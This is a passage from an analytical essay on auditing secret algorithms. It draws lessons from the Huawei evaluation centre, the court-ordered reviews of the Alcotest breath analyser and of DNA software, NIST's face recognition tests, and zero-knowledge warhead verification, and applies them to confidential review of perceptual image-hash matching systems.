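The Huawei centre is the best evidence that a confidential review can find what outsiders would miss. Only people with the source code could have noticed that Huawei was withholding part of it. The reviewers' pressure also led to repairs. In 2018 the board demanded that Huawei replace an outdated operating system running on a very large number of circuit boards. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the phone companies had fixed or replaced about half of the boards, and another 23 percent had reached the end of their supported life. In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*, the government credited the centre with giving it more knowledge of Huawei's risks than any other country had.

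The board's harsh findings also made its statements more credible, although a Huawei executive sat on it and members agreed the reports unanimously. By publicly refusing to give full assurance three years in a row, the board showed that it could withhold approval. Neither the Skipjack reviewers nor the experts whose favourable assessments Apple published in 2021 had to show this.

But outsiders had to take even the Huawei findings on trust. The government would not say which equipment the centre had examined, calling this information "commercially sensitive" in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*. Lidington (2019) explained in a minister's written answer, *Huawei*, that major networks had access to the centre while smaller companies could read the annual report. Users of either kind of network could not find out whether a particular mast ran reviewed code.

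### Terms for reviewing a secret hash or classifier

A perceptual hash is easier to review than Huawei's source code in one respect, because the function is small. In 2019 the Huawei centre had about one employee for every product it evaluated, and still could not vouch for the code's quality. Skipjack was small enough for five people to understand in a few weeks. But cryptographers had a clear standard for Skipjack, which was whether any attack was faster than trying every key. There is no such standard for a perceptual hash, which makes errors even when it works as designed. A reviewer should therefore publish measurements, such as the false positive rate per pair of images for each type of picture, and the size of the test. Readers would learn much less from a finding of "no significant risk", and nobody could check it later.

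The Skipjack reviewers' third conclusion was that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping its design secret, because its keys would still protect the messages. A hash reviewer also could not conclude this about a second-stage hash like Apple's, which relies on secrecy. The reviewer would have to estimate how much protection would remain after a leak, and the leaks of NeuralHash and PhotoDNA suggest planning for one.

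The review should cover the hash list, the thresholds and the server software that calls the function, since a system can be weak even if its function is sound. Reviewers who build the complete program themselves can make sure that the vendor has left nothing out. For software on phones, they could then publish the hash of the matching component so that others can compare it with the hash of the component on their own phones. For a company's servers, remote attestation could supply the hash for the same comparison.

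Reviewers usually can't rebuild a classifier from its training data the way programmers rebuild software from source code, because retraining a neural network seldom gives identical weights. But copies of a finished weights file are identical, so a published hash is enough to identify it. Reviewers must test the version the company ships, because an update can change the error rates, as Apple's unannounced update to NeuralHash did. Comparing hashes would show that the file had changed, but someone would still have to review the new version.

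A reviewer's independence depends more on who controls the work than on who pays for it. The centre that Huawei paid for criticised the company every year, because the state vetted the staff, chaired the board and approved the work programme. This arrangement would be harder to copy for image matching. Phone companies trusted GCHQ to protect them from a foreign supplier, but many critics of on-device scanning fear that governments will add other pictures to the list, so a board led by an intelligence agency would not reassure them. A better panel would include a child protection organisation that can legally see the images, cryptographers from several countries, and a civil liberties group with the right to choose what the panel examines next.

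The agreement with the vendor should also let reviewers publish everything except the secret itself, including any refusal by the vendor to answer their questions. The vendor can still decline to renew the agreement, but a court order, discussed next, does not depend on the vendor's consent.

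## Breath-test and DNA software in court

A prosecutor needs a judge to admit a machine's result as evidence, and the judge can first insist that the defence gets a fair chance to test the machine. This gives courts a power over secret code that ordinary auditors lack. New Jersey courts have used it on a breath analyser and on a program that interprets DNA. Experts found an error in the breath analyser's code that earlier tests had missed.

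### Two firms read the Alcotest's code

Draeger Safety Diagnostics makes the Alcotest 7110, which estimates the alcohol in a driver's blood from breath samples. In New Jersey a result of 0.08 percent is enough for a conviction. Twenty defendants challenged the machine, and Draeger at first refused to show them its source code. The retired judge who heard the evidence had to rely on black-box tests, in which the machine measured samples of known strength.

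In *State v. Jane H. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court saw considerable force in the argument that how a machine works hardly matters if it keeps getting known samples right. But because constitutional rights were at stake, the court sent the case back for a review of the code once Draeger had joined as a party. Its order for the review, *State v. Chun*, limited it to whether two versions of the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests.

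According to Slashdot's *Court Orders Breathalyzer Code Opened, Reveals Mess*, the defendants hired Base One Technologies and Draeger hired SysTest Labs, and both firms found the code badly written and not based on any defined standard. DUI Central's *Breathalyzer Software Revealed* quotes Base One's conclusion that the software would not pass US industry standards. Base One also thought that most of it consisted of general algorithms that were "not really unique or proprietary", which weakened Draeger's reason for keeping the code secret. The defence expert told the court that the code contained thousands of errors, and Draeger replied that most were matters of style.

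Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, found the consequential error in the Alcotest's software. The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol. A driver normally gives two breaths, and the machine reports the lowest of the four readings, truncated to two decimal places. If the readings differ by more than a set tolerance, the machine takes a third breath, which brings the total to six readings, but the programmer had reserved memory for only four. The overflow altered the second breath's fuel cell reading, so if that reading was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

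Suppose a driver produced these readings:

| | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First breath | 0.092 | 0.091 |
| Second breath | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Third breath | 0.082 | 0.081 |

Only the second and third breaths agree within the tolerance. The correct result is the lowest of their four readings, 0.079, which the machine should truncate to 0.07, below the limit. With the error, it would report 0.081 as 0.08, and the driver would be guilty.

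Tests on known samples could easily miss this, because consistent samples give consistent readings and seldom trigger a third breath. The court estimated that up to 5 percent of drivers would ordinarily need one. The State had also doubled the tolerance, which made third breaths even rarer and partly hid the error. A comparison of test results from two places that used different tolerances showed the effect of that change without access to the code.

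### Why the court still accepted the machine

The court concluded that only one of the four main complaints about the code, the memory error, could produce a wrong report. The machine still printed all six readings correctly, so anyone could work out the right result with a worksheet. The court ordered the State to recalculate the results in every pending case with three breaths and to have the software corrected. The State also had to restore a disabled function that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error and make the machine print its software version on every report.

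The court should have been more worried that the software uses the infrared reading to adjust the fuel-cell reading. Draeger's programmer, Brian Shaffer, revealed this near the end of his testimony. An old fuel cell reacts slowly, and the machine stops measuring before the reaction is over, so the reading is too low. When the machine detects this, it raises the reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. Draeger had promoted the two measurements as independent, and neither firm's expert had noticed the adjustment.

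The court had good reasons to think the adjustment was harmless. The machine measured known samples accurately, and the fuel cell reading was sometimes the higher of the two, which we would not expect if the software simply raised it to match the other. But the court also wrote that, after the review, it was confident that the code's errors "have been revealed". That confidence is hard to justify because two firms had read the code and missed a function that changes results.

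### Fixes that never came, and faults outside the code

Draeger wrote a corrected version of the software, but the State said that installing it would make the State's database of past tests unusable. In a 2013 order in *State of New Jersey v. Jane H. Chun*, the New Jersey Supreme Court let police keep the old version and the worksheets. The machines therefore still had the known error five years after the court ordered the correction.

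A more damaging fault lay in the calibration of the machines, which even a perfect review of the software would not have revealed. *New Jersey v. Cassidy*, a New Jersey Supreme Court case, concerned a state police coordinator who faced criminal charges and had calibrated machines used to test some 20,000 people. The judge who investigated found that the faulty calibrations had undermined the reliability of the results.

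The machine's successor, the Alcotest 9510, has not had a review like the one in Chun. Nine defendants challenged it, and in May 2023 the court took up the case of one of them, Colleen Cunningham, and paused many other prosecutions. Cunningham asked the State to pay for defence experts, since the outcome would affect drivers across New Jersey. The court refused, although it later made the State pay for daily transcripts. She withdrew her challenge, and the New Jersey Courts announced in December 2025 that the case was over because nobody was left to bring it (*Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters*, 2025). Individual defendants can still challenge the machine at their own expense.

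Two months later the state's Division of Criminal Justice told prosecutors which documents to give every defendant tested on the new machine. *NJ Attorney General Memo to Prosecutors* (Vercammen, 2026) reproduces the list of fifteen documents, which are mostly calibration reports and certificates and do not include the source code.

### A hidden rule in New York's DNA software

Ordinary DNA analysis compares a person's genetic variants with those in a sample at a set of places on the genome, called loci. It works poorly on a sample such as a swab from a gun, which may hold tiny traces from several people. Laboratories use software to interpret such mixtures, and the software reports a likelihood ratio:

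LR = P(data, if the suspect contributed) / P(data, if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. Programs typically calculate a ratio for each locus and multiply them. If three loci give 10, 5 and 0.2, the combined ratio is 10. The third locus is evidence that the suspect did not contribute, and a program that left it out would report 50.

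New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner used a DNA program called the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in thousands of prosecutions. The office resisted showing the code until a federal judge upheld a subpoena for it. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, then found that the program removed loci from the calculation, without notifying the user, when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. Neither the publications about FST nor its validation records mentioned this rule. Two computer scientists who advised the New Jersey court said that the rule tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The medical examiner's office phased out FST.

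FST had passed several validation studies. One article the court cited suggests the programmers may have added the rule after a validation study. If so, the study tested a different program from the one analysts used in criminal cases, and repeating it on the new version might have exposed the change without anyone reading the code.

### TrueAllele and the argument from validation

Corey Pickett was charged with murder after two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City in 2017. Some DNA from a revolver and a ski mask was unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the DNA data to Cybergenetics, a company in Pittsburgh. Its program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to both objects. His lawyers asked for the source code before cross-examining Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder.

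Perlin replied that the defence did not need TrueAllele's source code. He said that more than thirty validation studies supported the software, its methods were public, and anyone could test it online. The code had about 170,000 lines, which he estimated would take a person eight and a half years to read. A Pennsylvania appeal court had agreed in 2012 that scientists can validate a computer process without seeing its source code, and by 2021 eighteen courts had denied requests for TrueAllele's code.

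The New Jersey judges rejected this argument for several reasons:

- Only seven of the 36 studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the seventh.
- None of the studies examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. In 2016 a council of scientists advising the US president had called for independent checks of exactly this.
- The earlier rulings mostly relied on Perlin's testimony, on his studies and on one another.

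Upturn, a nonprofit that advised the court, added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the State had cited. The size of a study also limits how low an error rate it can establish. By the rule of three, even 1,000 mixtures without an error would be consistent with an error rate of 3 per 1,000.

In a draft review in June 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliably laboratories interpret DNA mixtures, including when they use software to do so.

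The vendors have a better case than the ruling suggests. The judges first wrote that analysts discovered errors in STRmix, a rival program, after its maker had to reveal the code, but later in the same opinion they accepted that testing had found those errors first. Testing also measures how often a program is wrong, which reading its code does not. Two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) complained that some briefs in the case had described its software incorrectly.

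### Trade secrets and protective orders

Cybergenetics offered to let Pickett's expert, Adams, inspect the code, but on terms that would have made a real review impossible. He could take only handwritten notes, under video surveillance, and would face an automatic $1,000,000 fine if he breached the agreement. Adams objected that he could not run the program or consult specialists in biology and statistics by email.

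The defence proposed a protective order instead. The expert would examine the code on a separate computer supplied by the company, and could run software on it and copy relevant lines into a sealed report. Nobody with a commercial interest in a competing product could take part, and a court could punish any leak. The appeal court agreed that such an order could protect both the company and the defendant. It held that defendants are entitled to the code and its supporting records, such as bug reports and change logs, if they show a "particularized need". Under the ruling, judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case.

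A protective order works well against the harm Perlin feared, that competitors would copy the code. The maker of a secret perceptual hash fears that offenders will learn to evade it, and punishing someone for leaking it would not undo that damage. The risk of a leak is still manageable if few people have access, as in the confidential reviews of Skipjack and Huawei's code.

### Who could challenge a match

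A person reported by a matching system faces an obstacle in court because the prosecution may not need the match as evidence. It can show the court the pictures themselves, so excluding the match would not necessarily weaken the case. The match is a lead, much like the face recognition search in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026).

In that case police investigating a murder ran a man's Instagram photo through face recognition software. One search ranked the defendant eighth of ten candidates, and another returned five pictures of him as its top five results. Prosecutors did not plan to mention the search at trial. NJSACOP (2025), the state's association of police chiefs, argued that the search had played only a minimal role and that the defendant should not get the source code. In June 2026 the court unanimously ordered the State to disclose which tool police had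 used, including its version and error figures, and how they had used it. The defendant, whose lawyer had admitted not knowing whether the source code would help, would have to show a particularized need before getting it.

By the same reasoning, a defendant in New Jersey could probably ask which hash function flagged a picture, what its error rates were and whether a person had looked at the picture before the report. The answers could help the defendant challenge the police search that followed. But the State can hand over only what it has, and a second-stage check would run on the company's servers. In a case cited in the memo that Vercammen reproduces, a judge refused to make the State produce Draeger's repair tests because the defendant had to subpoena the company for them.

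Many people with a false match would have no criminal case in which to ask for access to the secret part of the system. If a reviewer clears the pictures, their owner may never learn of the match. If the company closes an account and reports its owner, but prosecutors bring no charge, the owner would have to sue the company or complain to a regulator. The people with the clearest right to ask are defendants whom the reviewer, the police and the prosecutor all thought guilty, so a court would see few of the false matches that an auditor most wants to count.

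Even a defendant with that right may lack the money to use it, as in Cunningham's case. The Legal Aid Society, New York City's main public defender, obtained FST's code, and it has a continuing interest that a single defendant lacks. A law on matching systems could give such a body, or a regulator, the right to request a review without waiting for a prosecution.

Companies could also copy the feature that let New Jersey correct old Alcotest results. Each match report could include the version of every function used, the resulting codes and their distance from the listed entry, under seal if necessary. If someone later found an error like the one in the Alcotest, a court could recalculate past matches without relying on the company's account of them.

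## Testing sealed objects: face recognition software and nuclear warheads

Courts can order a company to disclose its code, but an examiner can learn a good deal about a secret object without looking inside it. US government scientists test compiled face recognition software that they can run but not read. Physicists face a harder problem because they want inspectors to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design.

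### Face recognition software in a government laboratory

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests two uses of face recognition. In one-to-one verification, the software decides whether two pictures show the same person, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many identification, it searches a gallery of stored pictures for the person in a new picture.

Developers give NIST a compiled library, a program file that other software can call, and keep their source code. NIST's instructions for a sister test of fingerprint software describe the procedure, and the face tests follow the same pattern. The developer wraps the algorithm in an interface that NIST defines, so that every program accepts the same commands and returns results in the same form. The developer then compiles the library, runs it on a small validation set and sends NIST the output with a signed agreement. NIST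 runs the library on its own machines against a sequestered test set, meaning data that it never shows to the developer.

Since NIST keeps the compiled copies, it can test them again whenever it gets new data. In March 2026, NIST added more than 2,000 previously unreleased prints to ELFT, its test of software for matching crime scene fingerprints, and ran every active program on them (ELFT, 2026). A developer who had tuned a program to older prints would have gained nothing on the new ones. In August, NIST began similar blind testing of AI models that interpret images, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026).

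By February 2023, NIST had evaluated more than 300 one-to-many face recognition programs from over 100 developers, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

### Comparing programs at the same false match rate

Face recognition software gives each pair of pictures a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. Each developer uses its own scale, so NIST sets the threshold from the results. It runs the software on pairs of pictures of different people and finds the score that only a chosen share of the pairs, the false match rate, exceeds. With 100 million pairs and a false match rate of one per million, the threshold is the score that just 100 pairs exceed. About 14,000 portraits make that many pairs, though pairs that share a portrait are not independent. NIST then applies the threshold to pairs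 of pictures of the same person and counts the misses. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, report one-to-one results in this form.

The same method makes the outside tests of hash functions easier to compare. On the celebrity portraits, NeuralHash made 12 false matches, while PhotoDNA made one at the stricter of its two thresholds and 32 at the looser. PhotoDNA would make 12 at a threshold between those two, where it would miss roughly a fifth of the near-duplicates, about a third as many as NeuralHash missed.

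Some uses of face recognition need no score threshold. NIST recommends one for automated uses where false positives must be rare, such as aircraft boarding. After a crime, police can ask for a ranked list of candidates and look through it. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often came first on the list, but with a score so weak that only a human could tell the true match from a false one. An on-device matching pipeline is closer to aircraft boarding, because it is automated until a reviewer sees the pictures.

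Results from 2026 show that a face recognition program's rank can vary with the type of picture. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported that in January a new program from the identity company Entrust ranked 178th at matching visa photos with border photos, up from 289th for its predecessor. The same program ranked 131st at matching border photos with kiosk pictures. The leaders changed little in the next update, apart from a strong new entry by the American company ROC, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In August IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its program had achieved top performance in the one-to-many test. Customers should still check the category closest to their own pictures, because in 2023 different developers led for profile mugshots, webcam pictures and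 photos taken more than ten years apart.

NIST can also measure how error rates differ between groups of people. A 2019 study listed on NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page examined nearly 200 algorithms. With one threshold for everybody, many had false match rates at least ten times higher for some groups than for others. NIST now publishes false alarm and miss rates by sex and region of birth for the one-to-many programs.

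### The copy tested and the product sold

A NIST result applies only to the file that NIST ran. The fingerprint test evaluates the algorithms at the core of an identification system, in NIST's words "not the system itself", so it does not cover the customer's threshold, cameras or staff.

NIST also does not check that the file is the product on sale. NIST's *identy+0001* (2026), a report card on one fingerprint program, states that the developer supplied the product's name and version and that NIST did not verify them. A developer could submit a slow, accurate version and sell a faster one under the same name.

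NIST's *nec+0003 FRIFTE E1N Report Card* (2026) gives customers a partial remedy by listing MD5 checksums, short codes each computed from a whole file, for files the developer submitted. Anyone who has the product's files can compute their checksums and compare them with the listed ones. But cryptographers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 checksum, so a dishonest developer could prepare such a pair, submit one and ship the other. A stronger hash, such as SHA-256, would prevent this.

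Good results on NIST's pictures also may not carry over to other pictures. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) tested submitted programs on twins. A threshold set on unrelated people works poorly for them.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. A Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed on laboratory rollers. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. A compiled program could likewise detect a test from the way the examiner's software calls it.

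### Information barriers

Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than warheads. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to confirm that warheads were dismantled under an arms control agreement. To do this, inspectors would have to know that the object going into the dismantling plant was a warhead and not a dummy. Radiation measurements could show this, but they could also reveal the amount and arrangement of the nuclear material, which every nuclear state keeps secret.

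Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to solve this with information barriers, devices that measure the secret properties, analyse them internally and display only "pass" or "fail". Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain why both sides must trust the device. The host, the country that owns the warhead, fears that the device will leak secrets through a hidden channel. The inspector fears that the host has added a hidden switch that makes a dummy warhead pass. The inspector could check by taking the device apart afterwards, but the host will not want to release equipment that has held its secrets. Kütt and Glaser concluded that after thirty years of work nobody had built a device that satisfied both sides.

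Complicated electronics make the problem worse. One American prototype used four computers to collect the data and a fifth to combine them. Kütt and Glaser built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose processor dates from the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors. They argue that the chip has little room for hidden functions, and that nobody would have sabotaged it when it was designed to defeat an inspection device that did not yet exist. Their prototype detected subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes.

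The device also needs a rule for what counts as a warhead. It can check agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but Glaser, Barak and Goldston objected in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that the host would then know exactly which substitutes would pass. Alternatively, the device can compare each object with a template, which is a measurement of a trusted reference warhead. Pantex, the plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads, has used template matching since 1994 to identify plutonium cores in their containers, according to Glaser, Barak and colleagues in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020). A later version of the system needs only 16 numbers per object. At Pantex, though, the owner was checking its own stock and did not have to convince a rival.

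### A measurement with nothing to hide

The same three researchers proposed a measurement whose raw result would contain no secret in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014). They applied the cryptographic idea of a zero-knowledge proof to a beam of neutrons. The beam passes through the warhead and strikes an array of detectors, which record a shadow picture of what is inside. A suitable detector is a tube of gel in which some of the neutrons leave lasting bubbles. Bubbles from separate exposures add up, so the host can add some before the measurement.

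Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe an inspection as follows.

1. The two sides agree on a number, N, which is the count each detector would show if nothing stood in the beam.
2. The host, working alone, measures a warhead of the declared type. For each detector, the host works out how far the warhead keeps the count below N, and preloads the detector with that many bubbles.
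3. The host presents several preloaded sets of detectors. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind each object under inspection.
4. Both sides monitor the beam while the objects are exposed to it.
5. They count the bubbles. If an object matches, every detector shows N, apart from random variation.

Suppose N is 1,000, there are three detectors, and the host presents a dummy that differs from a real warhead only in the middle.

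| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's preload | 600 | 300 | 750 |
| Added by a genuine warhead | 400 | 700 | 250 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added by the dummy | 400 | 820 | 250 |
| Total for the dummy | 1,000 | 1,120 | 1,000 |

Counts of about 1,000 normally vary by about √1,000, or 32, so an excess of 120 is nearly four standard deviations and exposes the dummy. The genuine warhead gives a flat reading that the inspector could have predicted without measuring.

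The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything about the warhead either. If the host put in exactly 600, 300 and 750 bubbles each time, only the warhead's share of each count would vary. Over many inspections, the middle detector's total would vary more than the right one's, and the inspector could work out how many neutrons reached each. The host therefore uses the neutron source for the preload too, so that the preload varies in the same way. The variance of each total is then 1,000, regardless of how the count divides between preload and warhead.

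A dishonest host could prepare a second set of detectors to suit the dummy, with 600, 180 and 750 bubbles. If that set went behind the dummy, every detector would show 1,000. But the inspector chooses where each set goes, and half the time would put this one behind the reference warhead, where the middle detector would show 880. The host's chance of going undetected through five rounds would be 1 in 32, so Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 95 percent.

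Philippe and colleagues give a general limit. With n objects including the reference, and a probability of at most β that a mismatched pair passes anyway, the host escapes detection in one round with a probability of at most

1/n + β · (1 − 1/n)

For ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 19 percent. Three independent rounds would reduce it to about 0.7 percent.

### What the Sandia panel found

Experts at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, examined the proposal in September 2014. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), they judged the inspector's last-minute choice to be one of the proposal's most valuable features, because it works with any kind of detector and reduces the need to trust the equipment.

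They also found that a flat reading shows only that the objects are alike, and all of them might be empty containers. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead, or template, that other evidence has shown to be genuine. The 2017 paper *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* points out that every template method depends on the template being authentic. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) suggests an unannounced visit to a missile base, where inspectors and hosts would take a weapon at random and keep it under joint guard. This is reasonable, since a country that filled its missiles with dummies would give up its own deterrent.

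The panel's other main objection was that a failed test leaks information. In the example, the inspector can tell from the 1,120 reading where the dummy differs from the real warhead. If the beam failed to switch on, the detectors would show only the preload of 600, 300 and 750, and the inspector could subtract those numbers from 1,000 to get the warhead's shadow picture. For the same reason, inspectors cannot check the equipment by testing a known fake.

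### Experiments from 2016 to 2026

Philippe and colleagues ran the first experiment with stacks of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. They used seven detectors and added up ten exposures, for an N of 1,191. The matching object gave a flat reading, with deviations that chance would equal or exceed 47 percent of the time. Rearranging the cubes, adding a steel cube and removing one all produced unmistakable differences. Replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect, since chance would produce deviations at least that large 1.3 percent of the time. This fake would have passed with a 1 percent cut-off but not with a 5 percent cut-off, which would also fail one genuine object in twenty.

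Fast neutrons are a poor way to tell isotopes apart, such as those in weapons-grade and reactor-grade plutonium. Engel and Danagoulian used slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. They measured the reference and each candidate with the same filter in the beam, then compared the results. Only the host would know the filter's composition. With molybdenum and tungsten standing in for plutonium, the test rejected objects with the wrong mixture in about five minutes. A box made to look like the reference cylinder from the front failed the test once they turned it.

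Both designs put a secret into the equipment, either the preload or the filter. A team at Sandia removed it by placing two objects on opposite sides of one detector, inside a rotating mask. Each half of the mask is the negative of the other, so whatever blocks the radiation from one object lets it through from the other. In a simplified version, if the mask lets through a fraction m of the radiation from object A, the detector counts

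m · A + (1 − m) · B

If A and B are equal, the count stays the same as m changes. If A is 500 and B is 600, the count moves between 500 and 600. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025), Sweany, Marleau and colleagues ran twenty laboratory trials, and the alarm rates for mismatched objects agreed with their predictions.

In August 2025 the team tested two prototypes at Pantex on assemblies that resemble warheads but contain no explosives. Marleau (2025) writes in the *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* that the tests demonstrated both a match and a mismatch. If no identical pair was available, the plan let the team create the match from two measurements of one assembly, which is an easier test than matching two objects built separately.

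Kowitt and colleagues removed the computer instead. Their information barrier consists of about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray, and raw signals pass through only 15 of them. The device only counts neutrons in two agreed time windows. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. The team excluded data from periods when its neutron source was unstable. It has not yet tried the device on objects with the wrong shape.

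### A sealed copy of a second-stage check

A company with a secret second-stage check could do what face recognition developers do and give an examiner a compiled copy with a fixed interface. The examiner would run it on pictures that the first stage had wrongly matched, then publish the error rates. The company would never see the pictures, so the examiner could reuse them to test the next version. This needs little extra computing, unlike a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof. Ofcom decided against independent testing of this kind.

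The company's main risk is that the copy leaks. A developer whose customers already have its software risks little by sending NIST another copy, but a check like Apple's second hash was never meant to leave the company's servers. The examiner could instead bring the pictures and a computer to the company, but that computer would have the same trust problem as an information barrier. The company would worry that the computer secretly kept a copy of the function, and the examiner would worry that the company had tampered with the computer.

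Kowitt and colleagues describe a procedure that would help. The inspector brings n identical instruments, the host chooses all but two to take apart, and the inspection uses the remaining two. If the inspector had rigged two of them, both would survive with probability 2/(n(n − 1)), or 1 in 45 for ten instruments. If only one of the ten were rigged, it would survive one time in five. An examiner using ordinary laptops could afford to bring many more, and with 100, a single rigged laptop would survive one time in 50.

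A sealed test would still miss a company that ran a different check in daily use. The equivalent of the road test would be to put known pictures through the live service. The curators could add a few harmless marker pictures to the lists for both stages, and the examiner could upload enough of them from ordinary accounts to pass the match threshold. The examiner could then compare those accounts with the alerts that reached reviewers to see how many the live system missed, without anybody handling illegal images. The curators would have to declare the marker pictures to whoever audits the list, since the company promises that the list contains only CSAM.

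### Comparison with a trusted reference copy

Once an examiner has tested a sealed copy, it can serve as the template for checking the copy in use. This is easier for software than for warheads because two copies of a program can be bit-for-bit identical, while two warheads of the same type differ slightly. Comparing the cryptographic hashes of the two copies is therefore enough, as with a reproducible build.

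It is harder to know whether the hash comes from the program the servers are running. The company owns the servers, as the host owns the warhead, and a chip that attests to the software is in effect the measuring device. If the company refuses attestation, the examiner can send the same pictures to the sealed copy and the live service and compare the answers. By the rule of three, 3,000 identical answers would show that the two disagree on fewer than one in a thousand pictures of that kind. Ordinary innocent pictures make a weak test, because any two reasonable checks would reject nearly all of them. The comparison needs pictures that are hard to classify, along with marker pictures that both systems should confirm.

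The Sandia panel's point about empty containers applies here because a faulty check matches a faulty reference perfectly, so the reference must pass the sealed test first. The examiner should also take the reference from a server chosen without warning, as inspectors would take a warhead from a missile base, so that the company cannot prepare a special copy for the test.

Failed comparisons leak information about software too. Each answer reveals a little about which pictures the check confirms, and someone who could choose each picture after seeing the previous answer might learn enough to defeat the check. The examiner should therefore choose all the pictures beforehand and publish only totals.

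Marleau and Brubaker's panel also pointed out that a zero-knowledge proof in cryptography only has to convince the person who takes part in it, whereas other countries would want to know that the host and inspector had not faked the result together. Users of a matching system are in the same position because they would not be present at the test. A second examiner, chosen by a different body and holding its own copy, could repeat the test and publish its own totals.
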